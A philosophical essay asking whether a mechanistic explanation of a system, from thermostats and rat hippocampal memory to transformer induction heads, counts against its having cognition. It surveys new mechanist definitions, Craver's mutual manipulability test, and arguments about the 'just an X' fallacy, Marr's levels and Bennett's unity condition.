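For a long time the model mechanism was something like a pocket watch. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* sets out the assumptions behind this picture. A mechanism was a machine with distinct parts in definite places. Each part had a job, so the machine could malfunction. Understanding the whole required reducing it to its parts and how they fitted together. A watch is also rigid, since it goes through the same movements whatever happens around it, and it runs only if someone winds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) associates the older idea of mechanism with seventeenth-century writers such as René Descartes and Robert Boyle, who hoped to explain all change by the movement and contact of matter, without the forms and purposes of Aristotle's physics.

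The philosophers called new mechanists began by asking how biologists and neuroscientists actually explain things. They argued that these scientists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts responsible for it, what those parts do, and how they work together. They wanted this account to replace the theory that explaining an event means deducing it from a law of nature and facts about the situation. One objection to that theory is that we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

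A mechanism in their sense has very little in common with a pocket watch. It needs no designer or purpose, and its parts may act partly by chance, affect one another in loops, or lie scattered through a larger structure. Most new mechanists also deny that their explanations are reductive, because a part can behave differently inside an organised whole than it does alone, and the whole may belong to something larger that affects it in turn. Molina Marchese (2026), in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations*, argues that such explanations are reductive because they depend on identifying types of mental state with types of brain mechanism. This dispute does not help the deflationist, because if mechanistic explanation is reductive, neuroscientists who explain human memory mechanistically are reducing it too.

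### Three definitions

In the best-known definition, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) describe mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, illustrate this with one nerve cell signalling to another. The entities include a chemical messenger, the packets that hold it, and the receptors on the receiving cell. A voltage change in the first cell's membrane starts the process. The packets then release the messenger into the gap between the cells, and it acts on the receptors until it is deactivated.

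William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) call a mechanism "a structure performing a function" through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Stuart Glennan's minimal definition of 2017 asks for less:

A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for that phenomenon.

The definitions differ on unusual cases. Machamer, Darden and Craver require *regular* changes, which seems to exclude a chain of events that happens only once, such as the series of failures that sinks a ship. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's "function" may exclude processes that serve no end, such as the greenhouse effect, which warms the Earth because certain gases let sunlight through but absorb the infrared radiation the ground gives off. Glennan's definition allows both cases, and many authors have adopted it.

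Roige Mas (2022), in *Repositioning Cognitive Kinds*, further distinguishes two definitions of a mechanism. Bechtel and Abrahamsen define it as a stable system with its own function, such as the one that enables people to recognise faces. Machamer, Darden and Craver define it as a causal process, which may involve several things that have no special connection with the result. Roige Mas's example is placebo analgesia, which is pain relief from a treatment with no active ingredient. Both examples come from psychology, so both definitions allow for mechanisms in the mind.

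On all these definitions, a mechanism is a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. A heart has a mechanism for pumping blood and a somewhat different one for making a thumping sound. So a rock lying in a field has no mechanism if it isn't doing anything that needs one. Its weight doesn't need one either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes mechanisms from aggregates, such as a pile of sand, whose mass is the sum of the masses of its grains. Rearranging the grains wouldn't affect the total, whereas a clock would stop if its parts changed places.

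The proposed criterion therefore has trouble with a rock, the least controversial example of a non-cognitive thing. A deflationist could count the jostling of molecules in a warm rock as a mechanism, but then almost anything would seem to count as one. Hochstein reports a similar worry from the philosopher Michael Silberstein, who argues that the idea of a mechanism may become trivial if mechanists no longer require that scientists can break a system down into parts with definite locations.

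### Which parts belong to a mechanism

A thermostat's plastic cover is part of the thermostat, but it does nothing to regulate the heating. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for distinguishing such parts from the working components of a mechanism. Let S be a whole system and ψ what it does, and let X be one of its parts and φ what that part does. X's φ-ing is a component of the mechanism for S's ψ-ing if:

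1. X is a part of S;
2. some intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing;
3. some intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Craver calls this *mutual manipulability*, and he takes the idea of an intervention from Woodward's account of causation. Neuroscientists already work in both directions. They disable a brain region to see how behaviour changes, and they give someone a task to see how the region responds. Craver uses the heart to show why one direction is not enough. A person's heart rate affects how well they can complete a word they saw earlier when given its first letters. But doing this task doesn't normally change their heart rate, so heart rate is a background condition and not a component of the memory mechanism.

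Critics objected that nobody can carry out the third step as Craver describes it. An intervention on the whole, in Woodward's sense, should affect the part only through the whole. But the whole's activity consists of what its parts are doing, so anyone who gets a rat to run through a maze has already changed what its brain cells are doing. In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich answered by treating a component as a causal step between an input and an output. An experimenter can then test it with ordinary causal experiments, changing the input to see whether the component changes, and changing the component to see whether the output does.

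Craver's test gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Craver himself discusses parts that seem relevant but fail the test.

### A thermostat

The phenomenon is that a room stays near 20 degrees. The parts responsible include the thermostat's metal strip and electrical contact, the furnace and the air in the room. The strip works the contact, the furnace burns fuel and the air carries the heat. These parts form a loop, because heat from the furnace bends the strip, which turns the furnace off. The mechanism for this phenomenon therefore extends well beyond the thermostat.

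A thermostat's bimetallic strip passes Craver's mutual manipulability test for being a component of a mechanism. Pushing the strip against the contact turns on the heating, and opening a window on a cold day makes the strip bend back and close the circuit. The plastic cover fails the test because changing it doesn't affect when the heating turns on, and making the heating turn on doesn't change the cover.

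### Spatial memory in the rat

One of Craver and Darden's main examples is spatial memory in rats and mice. In a standard experiment devised by the neuroscientist Richard Morris, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. After several attempts, it can swim more or less directly to the platform from wherever the experimenter puts it in, and this ability is the phenomenon to be explained.

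Craver describes the mechanism at four levels, each inside the one before:

- The animal finds its way around the pool.
- Its hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain, forms a kind of map of the surroundings.
- Connections between cells in the hippocampus become stronger when the cells are active together, a process called long-term potentiation.
- Molecules at those connections, called NMDA receptors, let calcium into the receiving cell, which begins the strengthening. They do this only when a chemical signal arrives while that cell is already active.

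The organisation is partly a matter of timing, since a signal that arrives when the receiving cell is quiet does not open the receptors.

Experimenters have intervened at several of these levels. In 1982, Morris and colleagues reported that rats with damage to the hippocampus had great difficulty finding the hidden platform, although they could still swim to one they could see. In 1986, Morris and other colleagues found that blocking the NMDA receptors with a drug also impaired the rats' learning of the platform's position. Recordings provide evidence in the other direction, from behaviour to cells. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus, now called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. When the rat moves to another spot, other cells fire. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate a few place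 cells in mice doing a memory task in a virtual environment, and this was enough to bias the mice's behaviour.

People also depend on the hippocampus. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of it, along with nearby tissue, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison could form hardly any new lasting memories of events. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, psychologists who study this kind of memory often divide it into encoding, storage and retrieval. They look for the parts responsible for each ability and may then divide those abilities further.

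A process can have a mechanism and still be cognitive, so the criterion fails. Remembering a route is a clear case of cognition, and neuroscientists explain it in the same terms that an engineer uses for a thermostat. If having a mechanism made a process non-cognitive, neuroscientists would show that a process was not cognition every time they successfully explained it.

Whether a system has a mechanism doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about it. A deflationist might point out that nobody has explained human memory completely, but that doesn't show that memory lacks a mechanism, and nobody has explained a large language model completely either.

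### An induction head

The networks behind current chatbots contain many small units called attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. "Attention" here means a set of numerical weights that determine how much information each position takes from the ones before it. Angius and colleagues warn against confusing it with the psychological process of the same name.

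Some heads specialise in continuing repeated patterns. If a story mentions Marisol Ferreira and the name "Marisol" comes up again later, these heads make "Ferreira" more probable as the next word. The general pattern, for any tokens A and B, is:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers produce this. The earlier head copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of "Ferreira" carries a trace of "Marisol". When "Marisol" appears again, the later head, called the induction head, gives most weight to the position with this trace. It copies information from that position, which raises the probability of "Ferreira". The later head can't use the trace until the earlier one has put it there, so models with only one layer do not develop induction heads.

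The circuit works for any A and B, including sequences of random tokens, so it isn't a list of common phrases. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that induction heads are ordinary attention heads that acquire this behaviour during standard training.

Angius and colleagues argue that the circuit fits Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition. Its entities include layers, tokens and vectors, and its activities are the mathematical operations they perform on one another. They also find levels like those in the hippocampus. The circuit contains one process that matches tokens and another that copies them, and it seems to contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text.

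The circuit also lends itself to Craver's test. To see how the whole affects the part, researchers give the model a repeated sequence and measure the head's attention weights. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), the sequence is 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 again. With N = 1,000 and a(i, j) for the weight that position i gives to position j, the head's induction score is:

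I = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

The position i − N + 1 comes just after the token's earlier occurrence. A head scores close to 1 if it puts nearly all its weight there. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

To see how a head affects the whole model, researchers disable it by replacing its output with zeros. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such an experiment on the learning of artificial sequences. With all their induction heads disabled, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) predicted the next token no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters remained above chance but did much worse than before. Disabling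 the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) sorted heads into groups by how strongly their weights connect them. Disabling the group that contained all five known induction heads reduced a model's ability to copy from earlier in the text by 94.7%.

In *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling only the head with the highest induction score had a significant effect in three models but a weak or non-significant one in the GPT-2 family, plausibly because other heads do the same job. If so, the disabled head may still be a component. Craver's test allows for this because passing it is sufficient but not necessary for being a component. The same problem comes up in neuroscience when one part of the brain can compensate for damage to another.

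The evidence is also weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models built only from attention layers, but only correlational evidence for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the basic principle remains the same.

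A thermostat, a rat's hippocampus and a language model all contain mechanisms, and scientists identify the parts by the same sort of experiment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks seek mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, and that they should not expect to find one correct way of dividing a network into parts. Biologists also describe mechanisms within mechanisms, and choose the level that suits their purpose.

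Having a mechanism is not evidence for or against cognition. A thermostat has one too, so the parallel between an induction head and the hippocampus doesn't show that the induction head remembers anything.

### Machines and organisms

A deflationist could return to the older picture and say that cognition is incompatible with *clockwork*. The brain would not count as clockwork, but language models may not either. Williams and colleagues note that a network's obvious structural components, such as its individual units, often have no clear role. Whatever roles the parts do have come from training rather than a designer's plan.

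The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson offers a better way to separate machines from other systems. In a 2012 paper, he distinguished two current uses of "mechanism", which can mean the inner workings of a machine or any step-by-step causal account of how something happens. Organisms have mechanisms in the causal sense, but Nicholson denies that they are machines. In *Organisms ≠ Machines* (2013), he argues that a machine's purpose is extrinsic, because it serves the ends of its maker or user, while an organism's purpose is intrinsic, because its activities keep the organism itself in existence. A watch's gears can also exist before the watch does and survive if it is taken apart, whereas an organism makes and replaces its own parts, and most of them don't last long without it.

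Suppose, then, that a system is non-cognitive if it is a machine in Nicholson's sense. This criterion covers thermostats, calculators and language models, but not wasps or people. It misses rocks because they serve no purpose, but a deflationist could use the calculator as the example of a non-cognitive system instead. People can also apply the criterion without first deciding whether language models think.

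It is hard to explain why being a machine should exclude cognition. Serving someone else's purposes cannot be the reason, because a sheepdog serves a farmer's purposes and is still cognitive. Perhaps the reason is that a machine does not maintain itself. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela offered a theory of this kind, claiming that living is itself a process of cognition, with or without a nervous system. Philosophers who developed their ideas add that an organism has to keep itself going, so some things in its surroundings are good or bad for it, which gives those surroundings a meaning. Nothing is good or bad for a thermostat in this way. But on Maturana and Varela's view, grass and bacteria are cognitive systems. Most people who compare chatbots to thermostats would probably not want to say that, and an inflationist need not accept the theory.

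The criterion is also unclear about single processes. If a device took over memory encoding from a patient's damaged hippocampus, it would be odd to say that the patient no longer formed memories, even though the device is a machine. Someone who accepts the criterion can answer that the device's activity counts as cognition only because it belongs to a living person. That may be right, but anyone who gives this answer concedes that a machine can carry out the steps of encoding a memory.

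Some dispute that scientists separate mechanisms from machines this clearly in their own thinking. According to Hochstein, Lauren Ross argues that when biologists speak of a mechanism, they rely heavily on a comparison with machines such as car engines and clocks. If Ross is right, scientists will continue to associate the word with clockwork even when they know that cells are not clocks.

### Mechanisms that control other mechanisms

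Another proposal, from Bechtel and Leonardo Bich's *Grounding Cognition* (2021), divides an organism's mechanisms into two types by what they act on. *Production mechanisms* do work such as obtaining food, building tissue and moving the body. *Control mechanisms* measure conditions inside or outside the organism and adjust the production mechanisms accordingly. For example, some bacteria swim by rotating long filaments. The motors that turn the filaments are production mechanisms, while the proteins that detect nutrients and change the motors' direction form a control mechanism. Bechtel and Bich say that control mechanisms make decisions, and consider this the basis of cognition.

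If cognition requires control, then a system with no control mechanism is non-cognitive. This criterion correctly excludes the rock, which has nothing to decide because it can't adjust what it does in response to any measurement. But it doesn't exclude a thermostat, which measures temperature and controls a furnace, or a Watt governor, which measures and controls the speed of a steam engine. Even a calculator has circuits that select which operation the rest of it performs. An induction head can be described similarly, because one of its calculations determines where it takes information from and another determines what it passes on.

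Bechtel and Bich would not have to accept thermostats as cognitive, because they are writing about organisms, which use control to keep themselves alive, whereas a thermostat controls heating for the benefit of people. But if thermostats are excluded because they don't maintain themselves, this criterion becomes a version of the one that separates organisms from machines. Bechtel and Bich also emphasise that an organism has many control mechanisms that affect one another, with none in overall charge. But McCarthy's house already had more than one thermostat, and a heating engineer can build a system like the one they describe.

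The table shows how the three proposals classify the six systems. "Yes" means non-cognitive in the first two columns, while "no" means non-cognitive in the last.

| System | A mechanism produces its behaviour | It is a machine (Nicholson) | It contains a control mechanism (Bechtel and Bich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Doubtful | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | Depends on how someone builds it |
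| Digger wasp | Yes | No | Yes |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Arguably |
| Human | Yes | No | Yes |

### Explanations without mechanisms

Some philosophers and scientists think the best explanations of certain cognitive abilities are not mechanistic. If they are right, a deflationist could revise the criterion so that a system is non-cognitive if mechanisms explain *everything* it does.

One group of objections comes from dynamical explanations, which describe how a system changes over time without saying what its parts are. A well-known example concerns people who wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. As they speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. They do not switch the other way. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with one equation:

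dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Here φ measures how far the two fingers are out of step, with 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement. A small disturbance ε to the parallel movement changes at the rate (a − 4b)ε, so it dies away while 4b is larger than a. The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up, and once 4b is smaller than a, the disturbance grows and the parallel movement breaks down. A small disturbance to the mirror-image movement changes at the rate −(a + 4b)ε, so it always dies away.

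None of the symbols stands for a muscle or a nerve cell, but the equation predicts when the switch will happen and shows why it goes only one way. Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein regard such dynamical models as explanations in their own right. David Kaplan and Craver reply that a model explains how a system works only if at least some of its variables correspond to components or activities of the mechanism. Otherwise it may describe the phenomenon precisely but doesn't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a description to the claim that a powder causes hallucinations because it has a hallucinogenic power.

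The comparison seems too harsh, because the equation gives us information about the switch that we didn't get from watching it. But the mechanists are right that it leaves open what about the nervous system makes the equation true. Many mechanists accept dynamical models as descriptions of how the parts of a mechanism change together over time.

Purely functional explanations raise a similar question. The philosopher Robert Cummins described how psychologists explain a complex ability by dividing it into simpler ones, such as dividing remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval. This analysis need not mention the brain, and the same functions might run on different materials. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that these analyses are *mechanism sketches*, descriptions of mechanisms that leave out physical parts. Angius and colleagues point out that Cummins himself thought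 an analysis becomes an explanation only once someone identifies the structure that performs each function.

Some explanations may omit details deliberately. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists sometimes explain why a circuit performs a computation by showing that the computation solves a problem efficiently, and that adding details about the cells would not improve the explanation. According to Hochstein, Craver and Kaplan answer that such models still describe mechanisms, but abstractly. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word "mechanistic".

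The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists inferences among the things that are not mechanisms. People reason by means of mechanisms, but a step plausibly counts as an inference because of the logical relation between premise and conclusion, not merely because one thought causes another. Something similar is true of calculators. The circuits explain why the display shows 12 after someone enters 7 + 5, but they don't explain why 12 is the correct answer.

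The revised criterion has the same difficulty with dynamical and functional explanations. If T is the temperature of a room and Tₒ the temperature outside, then a simple equation describes how the room warms and cools:

dT/dt = hs − k(T − Tₒ)

The number s is 1 while the heating is on and 0 while it is off, h depends on the heater, and k depends on how well the walls keep in the heat. The equation has no term for a metal strip. A functional analysis describes the thermostat as measuring the temperature, comparing it with a setting and operating a switch, which would be just as true of an electronic model. For language models, Angius and colleagues report that several groups have shown in-context learning to be mathematically equivalent, under certain conditions, to standard statistical methods such as regression. They observe that these results are often mathematical descriptions and not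 mechanisms in the proper sense. Whether such explanations of thermostats and language models are non-mechanistic or are incomplete descriptions of mechanisms, the same is true of the explanations that psychologists give of people.

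## The inference from a mechanistic description to the absence of cognition

People have mechanisms too, so having one doesn't make a system non-cognitive. Many deflationists argue instead from what a language model's mechanism consists of. Cappelen and Dever quote the computer scientist Cal Newport, who attributed ChatGPT's brilliance to "the relentless churning of endless multiplications", and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who called such models little more than "autocomplete on steroids".

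The multiplications are real. A network's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers, and at each layer the program multiplies the list of numbers for each token by several of them. It also does something else in between, because two matrix multiplications in a row amount to one:

B(Ax) = (BA)x

If the program did nothing but multiply by fixed matrices, a hundred layers could do no more than one. The other operations are simple arithmetic as well, though, and a deflationist can add them to the list without weakening the argument:

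1. A language model produces its text by multiplying matrices and predicting tokens.
2. So a language model only multiplies matrices and predicts tokens.
3. Something that only multiplies matrices and predicts tokens does not think.
4. So a language model does not think.

Both sides can accept the first line, but the word "only" is ambiguous. It may mean that the model does whatever it does by these operations. The second line then follows from the first, but the third needs support, because thinking might be one of the things the model does by these operations. Or "only" may mean that the model does nothing else, thinking included. The third line is then trivially true, but the second no longer follows from the first.

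### "Just an X" and "just a machine"

Cappelen and Dever call the step from "it is X" to "it is just X" the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but nobody would infer that he is just a basketball player. They think the word "just" persuades by encouraging a dismissive attitude, and that it works best when we poorly understand the thing's other features. A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but people who are told this still believe it is also a work of art.

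Another of their examples, a hundred-dollar bill that is "just" dyed linen and cotton, helps an inflationist less. The bill has value because of how people treat it, not because of anything the fibres do. A follower of Searle could accept the comparison and say that a chatbot's text has meaning only because people read it.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the redescription fallacy to argue that a system cannot model a cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract terms. They give the example of a piano, which is a collection of hammers striking strings but can still produce harmony. The same reasoning, they point out, would show that a brain has no cognition, since brain activity is a collection of neural firings.

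Millière and Buckner allow that the inference is valid if there is also evidence that a system fitting the description inherently cannot have the capacity in question. For example, a thermostat's state preserves practically nothing about the past except which of its two limits the room reached last, so we can conclude that it doesn't remember yesterday's temperature. By contrast, "it multiplies matrices" is true of a network both before and after training. The untrained network produces gibberish and the trained one may produce a competent essay, so we cannot infer from the description which capacities either of them has.

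A related dismissal is that a language model is just a machine. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, distinguish a strong and a moderate version. The strong version holds that attributing cognition to a machine is a category error because cognition is by definition a human capacity. They accept that this argument is logically valid but consider the definition too restrictive to be useful. Animal researchers made progress by extending concepts once reserved for humans, and the definition would rule out applying those concepts to animals as well as to machines. It also settles the dispute by stipulation, so it could never serve as a shared standard.

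The moderate version permits talk of machine cognition in principle but demands very strong evidence for it. The usual reason is the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to credit even the simplest programs with thought. Hussain and colleagues reply that people also have the opposite bias and regard their own cognition as exceptional. They cite studies in which people relied more on human advisers than on algorithms that performed equally well or better. These studies are weak evidence of what people believe about cognition, since a patient may prefer a doctor's advice to a program's without having any view on whether the program thinks. But Hussain and colleagues are right that a bias in one direction doesn't by itself justify a higher standard for machines. They ask critics to say which form of cognition they mean and to apply the same criteria to people.

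Some of the writers who say "just" also name something specific that the system lacks. In the passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, Newport also claims that ChatGPT has no memory of past conversations and no model of its surroundings, and people can check both claims. Hussain and colleagues exempt Searle, and Bender and Koller, from their criticism because these writers argue specifically that meaning is missing.

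### Superfluity and exclusion

Cappelen and Dever consider whether a more careful sceptic might add a premise:

1. A language model is a statistical predictor of text.
2. This fact fully explains everything the model does.
3. So a language model is just a statistical predictor of text.

The new premise closes the gap only if a full explanation of one sort rules out another. Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments of this kind, which appeal either to how developers trained a model or to how it works now. They distinguish *superfluity* arguments, on which we don't need a mental state to explain the behaviour, from *exclusion* arguments, on which the mental state cannot be the explanation because the model doesn't meet some requirement for having it. The two distinctions give four kinds of argument.

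| | Superfluity: we don't need the mental state | Exclusion: the mental state isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| How the model was trained | A model's reports of conscious experience are no evidence of experience, because its training text is full of such reports | Coherent text is no evidence of understanding, because understanding requires a history of communication with other speakers |
| How the model works | Apparent assertions are no evidence of beliefs, because successful next-token prediction explains them | Avoiding "pain" in a game is no evidence of pain, because multiplying matrices involves no body and pain requires one |

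Only an exclusion argument provides a standard for non-cognition. A successful superfluity argument removes a reason to believe that a system has a mental state, but the system may still have it. In practice, that may be enough to deny the state. Most people deny that rocks have beliefs simply because nothing a rock does gives them a reason to think otherwise.

Exclusion arguments need a requirement that both sides accept. For example, researchers still dispute whether conscious experience requires a body, so an inflationist need not accept the premise that pain requires one.

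For a superfluity argument to succeed, Grzankowski and colleagues require two conditions:

- *Competition*: accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one.
- *Better explanation*: the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

They think the first condition often fails. A neuroscientist and a friend can each explain why someone reached for a glass, and most people don't think the two explanations compete. A deflationist therefore has to either accept that the same reasoning debunks human minds or explain why the explanations compete for a language model but not for a person. Explanations in terms of training face a similar difficulty, because "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to find the word that follows logically. It may do so without reasoning, but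 its training on prediction doesn't show that it finds the word that way.

The second condition usually depends on parsimony, since the debunking explanation leaves out mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that parsimony decides only between explanations that are otherwise equal, and that these are not equally informative. Their example is the Sally-Anne task, a story in which one character moves an object while another is away, and the person or program being tested has to say where the absent character will look for it when she returns. If a model passes because it can track what others believe, it should do well on other false-belief tasks. The description "it multiplies matrices" predicts neither success nor failure on those tasks, because it would be true of the model in either case.

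That criticism is fair of the slogans but not of every low-level explanation. Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, handled "940" as one token but split "941" into "9" and "41", which helps explain why such models struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers. This explanation is informative and mentions no mental states, but it is compatible with the claim that the model can add, just as smudged handwriting can explain a child's mistakes without showing that the child can't add. A deflationist needs an explanation that is specific enough to be informative and also replaces the mental one.

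### Levels of description

Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives the name "architectural redundancy argument" to the claim that a complete account of a model's algorithm makes any mental description superfluous. His reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguished three levels at which we can describe almost any complex system that processes information:

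- The *computational* level is what the system does and why.
- The *algorithmic* level is the procedure by which it does this.
- The *implementational* level is the physical means by which it carries out the procedure.

Shevlin illustrates the three levels of description with the human sense of temperature. At the computational level, it monitors whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. At the algorithmic level, it compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors. At the implementational level, signals from neurons in the skin travel through the spinal cord to the brain. Nobody thinks the comparison is unreal because neurons carry it out. Shevlin treats next-token prediction as a computational description of a language model and matrix multiplication as an algorithmic one, and he argues that neither has much bearing on whether a psychological description also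 applies.

Marr's scheme shows that descriptions at different levels can be compatible, but it doesn't show that any particular system has a psychological level. Shevlin notes that none of Marr's three levels is psychological. A thermostat has all three. It keeps a room near 20 degrees by comparing the temperature with two limits, and a metal strip carries out the comparison. If compatibility between levels were enough to defend the claim that a chatbot has beliefs, it would be enough to defend the same claim about a thermostat.

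Shevlin accepts that low-level facts can count against some mental descriptions. He calls a mental concept *deep* if it depends on how a system produces its behaviour, and *shallow* if it largely does not. His example of a fairly deep concept is mental imagery. About 4% of people report little or no ability to form mental images, but they still do well on tasks such as imagining a rotated object, somewhat more slowly and more accurately than others. We say that they do the task without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of imagery, which suggests that the concept requires a certain kind of process as well as the right answers. Nausea and pain are deep for the same reason, and Shevlin considers a machine unlikely to have them unless it closely reproduces the relevant human processes. He regards belief and desire as shallow, since we usually attribute them based on stable patterns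 of behaviour.

Someone might object that this is only a fact about words. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether computers can think to asking whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this usage has no bearing on how fluids move. Shevlin largely agrees, but he thinks the everyday meaning of mental words still matters to someone who asks, "Does this chatbot understand me?"

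Given this distinction, a deflationist's mechanistic argument has a chance when the concept is deep, because a description of the mechanism can then show that the concept doesn't apply. Philosophers disagree about whether belief is shallow. Fodor required that beliefs involve inner representations with a definite internal structure, and Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum count discomfort at contrary evidence among the features of belief. On such accounts, the way a language model works could rule out its having beliefs. A less obvious problem for the opposite view is that the shallower the concept of belief, the harder it is to deny that McCarthy's thermostat has beliefs, since it also behaves in a stable pattern.

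Shevlin takes more seriously a superfluity argument based on a system's history instead of its architecture. Chatbots often talk about their feelings, but people write about their feelings constantly, so a program trained on their writing would do the same whether or not it had any. Descriptions of a system at different levels can both be true, but feelings and training are rival explanations of how this talk came about, and training is already sufficient. Grzankowski and colleagues agree that the two explanations plausibly compete in the case of reported experiences. There is also direct evidence that such reports can be unreliable. When Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices, the model announced that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The argument weakens a model's testimony about itself, but not other kinds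 of evidence, such as success at a new task. Shevlin suggests that even some self-reports could still count as evidence if they turned out to be accurate in ways that training alone would not explain.

### Bennett's unity condition

A mechanistic description of a behavior is sometimes a good reason to deny that cognition produced it. Jonathan Bennett, who wrote *Folk-Psychological Explanations* and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, imagines a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. We might naturally say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks it can get it by flicking out its tongue. Suppose we then find one fairly simple mechanism that links the fly's position to the tongue's direction, and the fly's distance to the moment of release. Bennett expects thoughtful people to stop attributing thoughts and wants to the chameleon in this case, and he takes their reaction to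 support his unity condition.

The condition, which came up earlier as an objection to Dennett, gives the deflationist a way to say when explanations compete. According to Bennett, a system has thoughts and wants only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs that:

1. falls under a single account on which the system acted each time because it thought this was the way to get a certain kind of thing; and
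2. does not fall under any one mechanistic generalisation.

A mechanistic generalisation, such as "whenever the animal detects this chemical, it waves its tentacles", links one *sensory* kind of input to one *motor* kind of output, or to kinds that differ only in the values of a few quantities. By contrast, the smell of a rabbit, the sight of its tail and a rustle in the grass form an *evidential* kind, because they are all evidence of a rabbit even though they have nothing in common as stimuli. If an animal responds to all of them in ways that tend to get it a rabbit, these pairs of stimulus and response have only that goal in common.

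Bennett defends the condition by asking why we shouldn't always prefer chemical explanations to explanations by belief and desire, since chemical explanations apply more widely and can be more precise. He answers that identifying a goal reveals a pattern that the chemistry would miss, and allows predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow". When a single mechanism already explains the same pattern, this reason no longer applies, and Bennett concludes that the talk of thoughts and wants is false, not merely unnecessary.

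That last step is open to question, because a redundant description can be true. Calling a triangle three-sided adds nothing once someone has called it three-angled, but it is still true. Bennett can reply that belief and desire are purely explanatory concepts, so a "belief" that explained nothing would not be a belief. An inflationist who thinks of beliefs as inner states with content may not accept this. The condition is therefore most persuasive to people who attribute beliefs in order to explain behaviour, including everyone who argues from what a chatbot says and does that it has beliefs.

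Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be acting on beliefs and desires. Bennett accepts this consequence for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, and sees no strong intuition against it. A creature that makes the same movement in response to many kinds of clue still meets his condition for acting on beliefs and desires. Bennett also corrects a misreading by Davidson, explaining that whether an animal has beliefs depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone has discovered it.

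### A thermostat, a missile and a chatbot

The thermostat fails the condition because the goal of keeping a room close to 68°F covers nothing beyond a switch that closes at 66 and opens at 70. Bennett treats desires as one kind of goal, but the condition applies to goals in general, so the thermostat can't be said to have a goal even if it is denied desires.

A homing missile is a harder case because its behaviour seems so purposeful. It climbs after an aircraft that climbs and turns after one that turns, and it appears to do whatever will bring about a collision. But many missiles follow a simple rule. A sensor in the nose keeps track of the target, and the missile turns at a rate proportional to the rate at which the direction to the target is changing:

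rate of turn = N × rate of change of the direction to the target

The constant N in the missile's guidance rule is often between 3 and 5. The rule steers the missile towards a collision without describing one, because the missile and its target will collide if the direction between them stays the same while the distance shrinks. The missile's climbs and turns differ only in the values of a few quantities, so by Bennett's standard a single mechanism covers them all. A basic heat-seeking missile will also chase a burning flare, because it responds to a hot spot, which is a sensory kind, and not to evidence of an aircraft. A missile that checks radar against infrared images and rejects flares would do somewhat better. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree and denies that it has anything to do with the difference between animals and artefacts.

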